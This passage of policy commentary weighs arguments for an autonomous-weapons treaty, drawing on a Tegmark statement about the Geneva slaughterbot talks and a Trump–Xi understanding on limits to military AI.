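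Treaty supporters can also draw on an argument Max Tegmark made about Geneva, though he did not mention Shenzhen. In the Future of Life Institute's statement of 21 November, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he rejected the common argument that international tensions are too high for new law, and said that disarmament had succeeded in hostile times before. The understanding supports him. If Trump and Xi could agree on a limit to military AI in the same week that Washington tightened its chip restrictions, hostility between them is a poor excuse for refusing to negotiate one. A sceptic would say they could agree only because the limit was so vague and required them to give up nothing.

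Tegmark wants frustrated states to take the issue to a forum without a veto. Neither Trump nor Xi could block a treaty there, but they could refuse to join, and the understanding would make refusing easier to defend at home. For the states that joined, the understanding would matter less than the treaty's terms on the loitering munitions and the target list, since Bessent's formula leaves both to the judgment of whoever uses them.
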